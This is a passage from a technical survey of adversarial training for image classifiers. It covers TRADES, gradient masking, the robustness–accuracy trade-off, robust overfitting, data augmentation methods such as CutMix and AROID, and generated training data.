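$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

These errors count images, so they change in jumps and have no useful gradient. Zhang, Xing and colleagues replace each with a smooth surrogate $\phi$, such as the logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-a})$, which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever $a\le0$.

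- For the natural error, the surrogate is $\phi(f(X)Y)$, which is ordinary training.
- For the boundary error, some $X'$ in the ball has a score whose sign differs from that of $f(X)$, so $f(X)f(X')\le0$. The surrogate is $\max_{X'}\phi(f(X)f(X')/\lambda)$, which is at least 1 in every such case. Its average is therefore at least as large as the boundary error.

The boundary term no longer contains the label $Y$. For a correctly classified image, the sign of $f(X)$ already equals the label, so the penalty can compare the clean and adversarial outputs with each other.

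For more than two classes, cross-entropy replaces $\phi$ in both places. Later work usually writes the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in\mathcal B_\epsilon(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),\qquad \beta=\frac1\lambda.$$

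The cross-entropy between the two outputs equals this divergence plus the entropy of $p(x)$. The entropy does not depend on $x'$, so both versions lead to the same attack, but the cross-entropy version also penalises uncertain predictions on clean images. Some papers reverse the order of the two outputs in the divergence, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues allow.

During training, TRADES uses PGD to find the $x'$ whose output differs most from the clean output, whereas logit pairing searches for an image that the network mislabels. PGD cannot start at the original image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there, so TRADES first adds a tiny amount of Gaussian noise.

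Zhang, Xing and colleagues proved that no tighter bound holds for every distribution of images and every classifier, though theirs may still be loose for a particular set of photographs. They checked it by training networks to separate the digits 1 and 3 at ε = 0.1. With λ = 2, the measured robust error was 0.57% and the bound was 0.67 percentage points higher, which made it more than twice the error.

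### A two-class example

Take an image of a cat and two possible networks. Network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the worst image in the ball, so the attack succeeds. Network B gives 0.7 and 0.6, so it is less confident but the attack fails. For network A, the two parts of the loss are

$$-\ln0.9=0.105,\qquad 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.4}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6}=0.551.$$

The same calculation for network B gives 0.357 and 0.022. The total loss depends on β:

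| β | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.359 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.378 |
| 6 | 3.409 | 0.486 |

Network A has the lower loss when β is below about 0.47, and network B has the lower loss when β is above it. Increasing β puts more weight on answers that stay the same under attack, relative to confident answers on clean images.

The penalty does not depend on whether the network's answer is right. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 on both the clean and adversarial images, the divergence is zero, and only the cross-entropy term, here 1.609, pushes the network towards the correct label. MART, a later method, therefore treats correctly and incorrectly classified training images differently.

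### What TRADES achieved on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a 34-layer wide residual network with ten-step attacks at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. With β = 6, the network had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under PGD-20. Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%. With β = 1, clean accuracy was 88.64% and PGD-20 accuracy was 49.14%. The published network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% and 47.04% under the same PGD-20 attack.

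A separate experiment with an 18-layer residual network shows how β moves both accuracies:

| β | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3. Between 3 and 5, clean accuracy falls by about two points for each point of robust accuracy gained.

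The lead of nearly ten points over PGD training in the original comparison has not held up. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained both methods with the same code and averaged three runs. These are the results at the standard l-infinity setting:

| Dataset and network | Clean, PGD training (%) | Clean, TRADES (%) | AutoAttack, PGD training (%) | AutoAttack, TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
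| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 | 79.67 | 46.74 | 47.62 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 | 85.35 | 50.96 | 51.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 | 55.39 | 25.02 | 24.51 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 | 59.51 | 27.27 | 27.71 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 | 46.75 | 17.07 | 16.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79 | 51.14 | 20.00 | 20.02 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES gains about 0.9 points of robust accuracy and loses two to three points of clean accuracy. On the other datasets, neither method is consistently more robust. The original lead probably came largely from differences in how the two networks were trained, since TRADES also leads by little more than a point under PGD-10 in the new CIFAR-10 runs. The main practical advantage of TRADES is that the designer can directly control the balance between clean and robust accuracy by changing β.

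### When TRADES overestimates robustness

TRADES has enough in common with logit pairing to raise the same suspicion of gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, confirmed it for some settings. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing nothing between runs except the random seed. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

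| Run | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable run has higher accuracy than the regular run on clean images and under PGD-10, but only about half its robust accuracy. The gradient-free Square Attack lowers the unstable run's accuracy far more than PGD-10 does, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

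Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. Low values of β, small batches, high learning rates and datasets with more classes all made this more common. On CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1, the counts were:

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
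| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3 or 6. The best-known TRADES setting, β = 6 on CIFAR-10, therefore seems fairly safe. The low-β results in the original sweep are less certain, because Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested those models only with PGD and trained them with smaller batches of 128.

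In the unstable runs, accuracy on adversarial training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, which suggests that the network had adapted to the training attack. The gradient of the divergence term also spiked when the instability began, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let $x^k$ be the image that PGD reaches after $k$ steps, and $g$ the gradient of the loss there. Apart from the limits of the pixel range,

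$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-(x^k-x)\cdot g.$$

FOSC is the largest further increase in loss that the gradient at $x^k$ predicts within the ball. It is zero if every pixel value has moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. A high value means the attack stopped at a poor point, as it would on a bumpy loss surface. But FOSC does not detect every kind of masking, because it is also zero when the gradient vanishes.

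Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update that briefly lowered clean accuracy. To imitate this, Li and colleagues compute FOSC after each epoch. If it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch and do not save the affected network. Across the unstable seeds, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99% and lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 27.63% to 24.50%. Regular runs averaged 20.09% and 24.40%, so the correction restores normal performance but does not improve on it.

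### Is the trade-off inherent?

In both the β sweep and the comparison with ordinary training, clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues constructed a case in which the classifier with the lowest natural error does not have the lowest robust error. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the class changes after every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows the intervals makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always move the input into an interval of the other class, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

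This example depends on classes that lie within ε of each other. Wang, Ye and colleagues cite a study of common image datasets by Yang and colleagues, which found that images of different classes are usually more than 2ε apart. The ε balls around such images do not overlap, so some classifier can label every point in every ball correctly. On this view, the trade-off comes from the training methods. The finding is strong evidence against the interval example as a model of photographs, but it does not show that training can find a suitable classifier that also works on new images.

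A shortage of data could explain the difficulty. Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes whose examples scatter around opposite means in $d$ dimensions. At a suitable noise level, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% natural error. Robustness to l-infinity changes of size $\epsilon$ requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, and with too few, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing under attack. Yet a classifier built from the true means is both accurate and robust when $\epsilon$ is small, so the difficulty here comes from having too few examples.

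Later work proved that unlabelled examples can fill this gap, in numbers proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. TRADES can use such data because its penalty needs no labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version of TRADES that adds unlabelled images to the loss and takes their target outputs from a network trained in the standard way.

The evidence suggests that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy at the usual perturbation radii comes mainly from data and training. At much larger radii the trade-off must become inherent, because an attacker who can turn every image grey can remove all the information needed to classify it.

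### The measured cost in published models

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much clean accuracy existing defences give up. He took all 186 robust classifiers from four RobustBench leaderboards and compared their clean accuracy with published figures for ordinary classifiers. One comparison was with the best ordinary classifier for the dataset, and another with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar architecture. The average differences, in percentage points, were:

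| Leaderboard | Classifiers | Mean clean (%) | Mean AutoAttack (%) | Gap to best ordinary | Gap to similar architecture | Gap to exact architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
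| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The gap to the best ordinary classifier overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because it includes any advantage of a larger or newer network. The architecture comparison is fairer but still rough. Of the 184 classifiers with a match, 94 were matched only to a related architecture. The last column excludes these and covers only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 classifiers. The accuracies of the ordinary classifiers also come from various sources with different training procedures, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR classifiers used additional data.

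CIFAR-100 has the largest gap, although ε is the same as for CIFAR-10. Limited data may explain this, since CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class, but its classes are also more alike, which could also contribute.

The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers published in 2020 averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 91.42%. The most robust classifier on the l-infinity leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, both far higher than the early TRADES networks achieved, so those networks had not reached a fixed limit. Bunzel's figures therefore measure the loss under the methods used so far, not the smallest loss that robustness requires.

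### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues examined whether the training images closest to a class boundary account for part of this loss of clean accuracy. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and picked out the correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make the network misclassify. Attacking these images at that smaller radius during training, or not at all, hardly changed robust accuracy, and using the smaller radius also improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images clearly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on the borderline images therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy without making the network more robust.

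They propose a goal called Robust Alignment, which differs from the idea behind logit pairing and TRADES. The network's internal response should not stay constant under attack but should change in proportion to the change in the image, as long as the label stays the same. If $h(x)$ is the output of any layer and Δ is the full adversarial change, then for every μ between 0 and 1,

$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\big[h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big].$$

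Training does not enforce this equation directly. The method, called RAAT, attacks borderline images at a reduced radius and adds a penalty based on two random augmentations of each image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$. It makes an adversarial version of each, blends the two, and compares the network's output for the blend with the same blend of the clean outputs:

$$\ell\Big(f\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big),\ \lambda f(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)f(\ddot x)\Big).$$

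With λ = 1, the penalty matches an adversarial output to a clean one, so it is closer to TRADES than its stated goal suggests. Wang, Ye and colleagues also prove that it restrains the network's higher derivatives, but the proof lets ε shrink to zero, so it provides little evidence about attacks at ε = 8/255.

RAAT improved slightly on PGD training. On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, it reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. It improved both accuracies in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and in the sixth it lost 0.06 points of clean accuracy. Added to ReBAT, a stronger method that uses weight averaging, it raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Bunzel lists 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, which is 9.3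 points above RAAT and 10.1 points above PGD training.

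## Cropping, cutting and mixing images during adversarial training

For several years, augmentation seemed to do little in adversarial training, although it usually reduces overfitting in ordinary training and should be even more useful in adversarial training, where overfitting does more damage. Huang and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding mixup, Cutout or CutMix to PGD training, and tests on larger networks gave similar results. Later work found that augmentation does help under certain conditions, which depend on how robust accuracy changes during training.

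### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 throughout training. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on adversarial training images kept falling. They named this decline in accuracy robust overfitting.

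Clean test accuracy usually keeps rising during the decline, so a designer who watches only clean accuracy will miss it. The same thing happened on other datasets. These are accuracies under l-infinity attacks, converted from error rates:

| Dataset | Radius | Best (%) | Final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
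| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. On ImageNet, accuracy varied so much between those epochs that the size of the fall is only approximate.

Because the decline begins after a drop in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules. The networks still overfitted, and their best robust accuracy was lower. Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy, but a large gap between best and final accuracy remained at every width. Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that occurs in single-step training.

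### Early stopping and the remedies that failed to beat it

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Choosing that epoch on the test images would slightly inflate the result, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 training images they had set aside. An 18-layer residual network selected this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% at its best epoch.

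Early stopping also accounts for most of TRADES's original lead over PGD training. The published TRADES network came from an early epoch and had 56.6% robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues continued TRADES training to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack.

They then tested common remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network, each at its best setting. The l1 and l2 penalties here apply to the network's weights, not to its input gradient.

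| Remedy | Best epoch (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3 | 53.1 (selected epoch) |
| l1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| l2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

No remedy, when trained to the end, did better than early stopping. Adding early stopping to mixup or the l2 penalty gained at most 0.4 points, which is too little to matter when the best epoch is chosen on the test set. Weak settings didn't prevent overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from fitting the data well.

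The exception was training on 500,000 additional photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, which reached 59.8% at its best epoch. Accuracy still varied widely from epoch to epoch, so early stopping remained useful.

### Cutout, CutMix and weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, combined augmentation with weight averaging and found, contrary to earlier work, that augmentation can help. Their baseline, pad and crop, adds a four-pixel border to a CIFAR-10 image and takes a random 32 by 32 crop.

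For Cutout, they used a square patch 16 pixels wide in the dataset's average colour and left the label unchanged. CutMix also mixes the labels of its two images, in proportion to the area each one fills. If the mask $M$ is 1 where the first image remains and 0 inside the patch, then

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and λ is the share of the area that the first image keeps. A 16 by 16 patch from a truck covers a quarter of a cat photograph, so the label becomes 75% cat and 25% truck. Unlike mixup, CutMix leaves each region of the picture looking like part of a photograph.

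Rebuffi and colleagues augment each image before attacking it. Augmenting after the attack was clearly worse, because covering or replacing a patch removes the adversarial change inside it.

Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights $\theta'$ alongside the trained weights $\theta$. After every update,

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta.$$

Training continues from $\theta$, and only testing uses $\theta'$. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs at a batch size of 512. Averaging needs memory for a second copy of the weights but no extra passes through the network.

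Their explanation is that the weight-averaged network approximates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. If the output changes almost linearly with the weights, averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. Three snapshots of one network during CutMix training had about the same robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right.

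This led to the hypothesis that averaging helps more when robust accuracy holds steady during training. Once robust overfitting begins, the average takes in worse and worse weights. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with a 28-layer wide residual network, TRADES and early stopping. The attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack, at 8/255:

| Augmentation | Without averaging (%) | With averaging (%) | Gain (points) |
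|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 | 7.47 |
| Pad and crop | 53.66 | 54.44 | 0.78 |
| CutMix | 52.53 | 57.50 | 4.97 |

CutMix without averaging scored 52.53%, a figure inferred from another experiment in which two separately trained networks together reached 56.35%, 3.82 points more than one alone. This was slightly worse than pad and crop, in line with the earlier failures. With averaging, CutMix was three points better than pad and crop. Robust accuracy stayed level late in CutMix training but fell with pad and crop, as the hypothesis requires.

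The row without augmentation fits the hypothesis less well, because that network probably overfits the most yet gains the most from averaging. One possible reason is that early stopping picked an epoch before the learning rate dropped, when large updates make the individual weights noisy and averaging removes the noise. The hypothesis may explain the difference between CutMix and pad-and-crop, but averaging can clearly help for other reasons too.

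A test of different values of τ supports the hypothesis more directly. For pad and crop, the best value was 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch, and longer averages lowered robust accuracy. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising as the average got longer.

### The size of the gain

The best network in these experiments was a 70-layer wide residual network with 267 million parameters. Trained with CutMix and weight averaging but no external images, it reached 60.07% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The previous best network of the same design also used weight averaging and reached 57.20%, so the 2.87-point gain came from adding CutMix. Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

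CutMix also raised robust accuracy by 2.00 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but by only 0.49 on SVHN. Photographs in SVHN often show several digits, and a pasted patch can cover the labelled one. The wide networks improved in both robust and clean accuracy with CutMix, but an 18-layer network gained 1.76 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.55 points of clean accuracy. This difference may partly explain why Huang and colleagues, who used a small 20-layer network and no averaging, saw clean accuracy fall by 12 points.

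Mixup reached 55.62% with averaging, well below CutMix. Mixup did best when most blends stayed close to one of the original images, while Cutout and CutMix did best with patches 20 pixels wide. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, and that patches leave it intact. Their tests of single alterations give this some support. Robust accuracy was 5 to 7 points below that of the median alteration when colours were inverted, and up to 4 points below when the number of brightness levels was reduced. An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), also trained on generated images.

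### Augmentation without averaging

Li and Spratling (2023) argued in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* that augmentation can work without averaging if it has the right hardness and diversity. Hardness is how difficult the altered images are for the network to fit, and diversity is how much the alterations vary. They found that greater diversity can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Greater hardness can raise robust accuracy up to a limit, while lowering clean accuracy.

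The augmentation IDBH (improved diversity and balanced hardness) applies a random flip, a shifted crop, a change of colour or shape, and random erasing, in that order. In a separate test, *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) found that the robust accuracy of a network trained with IDBH fell only from 50.66% at its best epoch to 50.00% at its final epoch. With the paper's own training method, robust accuracy did not fall, and weight averaging still raised it from 51.54% to 52.30%. Good augmentation therefore makes weight averaging less important, but averaging can still help.

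The evidence for diversity is less clear than the evidence for limiting hardness, because variety does not make up for every harmful alteration. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested alterations one at a time on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. Only contrast changes improved robustness on their own. Solarising, which inverts the brighter pixels, clearly reduced it but helped as one option in a varied set. On the ordinary CIFAR-10, however, Rebuffi and colleagues found that removing solarising and two other harmful alterations from a similar set raised robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%.

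Another way to limit hardness is to show the network easy and difficult versions of the same image. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on one simply augmented copy and several heavily augmented copies of each image, attacking each copy separately. The heavily augmented copies add variety, while the simple one keeps the training data close to the images the network will classify in use.

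### AROID, a learned policy

Finding good settings for IDBH takes a complete run of adversarial training for each candidate. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) instead trains a second network, the policy network, alongside the classifier. For each image, the policy network assigns a probability to every available flip, crop, colour or shape change, and erasure. Training then samples alterations according to these probabilities, so they can differ between images and change as the classifier improves.

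The policy network aims for alterations that make an image vulnerable but still recognisable. Let $\hat x$ be the augmented image, $\hat x'$ its adversarial version, and $\theta_0$ the weights of a network trained on clean images without augmentation. The policy network tries to increase

$$\big[L(\theta,\hat x',y)-L(\theta,\hat x,y)\big]-\lambda\big[L(\theta_0,\hat x,y)-L(\theta_0,x,y)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much damage an attack does after augmentation. The second measures how much the augmentation alone degrades an ordinary network's predictions, and λ limits this effect. A further penalty stops any single augmentation from becoming too likely or too unlikely.

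Most of the alterations have no usable gradient, so the policy network learns by trial and error. Once every five updates of the classifier, the policy network draws eight sets of alterations for the same images, scores them with the formula above, and makes the sets with above-average scores more likely. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, this search took 9.5 hours on one graphics card. The search for IDBH took 413 hours on the same type of card, although it covered only 80 combinations.

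On that network, ordinary flips and crops gave 48.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Drawing alterations at random from AROID's set raised this to 49.18%, and learning the probabilities raised it to 50.57%. The wider choice of alterations provided about two fifths of the gain, and learning the rest. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points with random choice but rose by 2.2 points with learning.

AROID also shows that a small loss late in training is not enough to make an augmentation good. On a 34-layer wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack accuracies were:

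| Augmentation | Best epoch (%) | Final epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 52.2 | 46.6 |
| Cutout | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| CutMix | 53.3 | 49.8 |
| AutoAugment (a policy tuned for clean accuracy) | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| IDBH | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| AROID | 55.9 | 55.0 |

AutoAugment loses the least but finishes a point below AROID. CutMix loses 3.5 points here, but it did not overfit in the curves of Rebuffi and colleagues. The two experiments used different training losses and activation functions, so CutMix may prevent robust overfitting only under some conditions. CutMix scored 60.1% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, almost seven points above its AutoAttack score. A comparison using PGD alone would have ranked it above AROID.

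### Vision transformers

The best augmentation for a convolutional network may not be the best for a vision transformer. Li and colleagues trained both types with PGD at 8/255. The last column uses Imagenette, ten classes from ImageNet, and a transformer that had already learned ImageNet. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen alteration. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs:

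| Augmentation | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 (%) | Transformer, CIFAR-10 (%) | Transformer, Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 52.26 | 46.72 | 66.47 |
| Cutout | 52.89 | 48.67 | 67.20 |
| CutMix | 53.38 | 47.24 | 70.20 |
| AutoAugment | 54.60 | 47.47 | 67.60 |
| TrivialAugment | 53.86 | 46.39 | 69.00 |
| IDBH | 55.29 | 49.63 | 69.93 |
| AROID | 55.91 | 51.25 | 71.32 |

On CIFAR-10, Cutout is the weakest addition for the residual network but beats CutMix, AutoAugment and TrivialAugment on the transformer. TrivialAugment helps the residual network and slightly harms the transformer. But the transformer trained on Imagenette does well with CutMix and gains little from Cutout, so the transformers do not all benefit from the same augmentation. The transformers were also trained for 40 epochs and the residual network for 200, which could change how much augmentation each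 one needs.

The learned policies transfer quite well. When the CIFAR-10 transformer used a policy learned for an 18-layer residual network, it reached 50.70%, which is 0.55 points less than with its own policy but more than with any other augmentation in the table. The type of network seems to affect the ranking of fixed augmentations more than it affects what a learned policy should do.

### Smoothed labels and perturbed weights

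Regularisation can address robust overfitting without changing the images. Label smoothing changes the target that the network should reach. For $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $s$, the target for class $k$ becomes

$$\tilde y_k=(1-s)\,y_k+\frac sK.$$

With ten classes and $s=0.1$, label smoothing assigns 0.91 to the true class and 0.01 to each other class. The loss is then lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.91, whereas with an ordinary label the network can always lower the loss by becoming more confident. Forcing a difficult image to fit therefore reduces the loss less. CutMix and mixup also soften labels, which may account for part of their effect.

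Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), from Wu and colleagues, adds a second attack during training, on the network's weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal B_\epsilon(x_i)}L(\theta+v,x',y_i).$$

The change $v$ must stay small relative to the weights. Training thus favours a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Researchers have also credited weight averaging with finding flatter regions. Li and colleagues combined both methods with AROID on the 34-layer network, with these AutoAttack accuracies:

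| Addition to PGD training | Flips and crops (%) | AROID (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.26 | 55.91 |
| Weight averaging | 54.29 | 56.67 |
| AWP | 54.34 | 56.98 |
| Weight averaging and AWP | not tested | 57.03 |

Averaging and AWP each add about two points to ordinary augmentation but only about one point or less to AROID. Adding both to AROID gains just 0.05 points over adding AWP alone, so the three methods appear to correct much the same problem.

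### Hard examples and memorisation

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, blame the hardest training images. They argue that adversarial training can fit these images only by memorising their labels, which teaches the network nothing that helps with new images.

Their theoretical argument uses a linear classifier with the logistic loss. An image's influence on the weights is proportional to $1-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the score for the correct class and σ converts it to a probability. If an attack lowers every score by 1, this factor rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard image with a score of 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy image with a score of 5. Attacks therefore widen the absolute difference in influence between hard and easy images, although the easy image's influence grows more in relative terms.

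Lee and colleagues then compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images, ranked by how often networks misclassified them during training. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images barely changed. Both the rise and the fall were stronger at larger ε.

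The timing alone is weak evidence because the network had already fitted the easy images, so any further fitting had to involve hard ones, whatever caused the decline. Pruning is a better test because it changes the training data. When Lee and colleagues removed hard images after 100 epochs, robust test accuracy rose, and by more than clean accuracy did in the same experiment with ordinary training. Results from Wang, Ye and colleagues suggest the same, since weakening the attacks on borderline images hardly changed robust accuracy.

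Pruning requires a cut-off between useful and harmful images, and Lee and colleagues found no practical way to choose the best cut-off. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, keeps every image and smooths its label in proportion to the image's difficulty. Easy images keep nearly ordinary labels, while training pushes the network less towards confident predictions on hard ones. They report that this improves robustness on several datasets and with several training methods.

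This argument is compatible with AROID, even though AROID makes images harder on purpose, if the harm comes from fitting hard images exactly. A photograph is harder to memorise when it looks different in every epoch than when it stays nearly the same for 200 epochs.

### Which explanation fits best

Researchers have attributed robust overfitting to too little data, memorised labels, wrong labels, and weights in a sharp region of the loss. They also disagree about which images cause it. Lee and colleagues blame hard images, while Yu and colleagues, whose work they cite, designed a remedy for overfitting on images with a small loss.

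The clearest evidence for a shortage of data comes from training with extra images, but it cannot rule out memorisation as the explanation, because a network that sees more images has less opportunity to memorise each one. In the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, robust overfitting disappeared when training included 500,000 extra images. AROID raised robust accuracy by 3.65 points without extra data, but by only 0.17 points when training already used 50 million generated images.

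Pruning can at least partly separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their kind. If only the number mattered, removing images should make robustness worse. Removing hard images improved it, so the kind of image matters too. Some hard images might still help a larger network, or one with more similar examples to learn from.

Sharpness is harder to assess as a cause. AWP and weight averaging both improve robustness, but a network that memorises less may also end up in a flatter region of the loss landscape. Their gains overlap with AROID's, as one would expect if flatness and augmentation both limit memorisation.

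Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, suggest applying IDBH to each image and sorting the images instead by how much the logits change relative to the pixels. Attacking only the 20–30% of each batch with the largest relative change gave robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of the other methods they tested. An image can have a low loss and still score high on this measure, so the images that most need an attack are not necessarily the hard ones that Lee and colleagues would remove.

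## Generated images as training data

Crops, patches and blends only alter images already in the training set, but adversarial training seems to need more images than the usual datasets contain. Researchers first collected extra unlabelled images and later used diffusion models to generate new ones. On CIFAR-10, generated images helped raise one large network design's accuracy under AutoAttack from 57% to almost 71%.

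### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, explained this need with the two-class model from the discussion of the accuracy trade-off, in which one example is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning needs a number that grows with $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. An example with label $y=\pm1$ is

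$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z,$$

where θ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers of typical size 1, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The learner averages $n$ examples, after reversing the sign of those labelled −1, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier:

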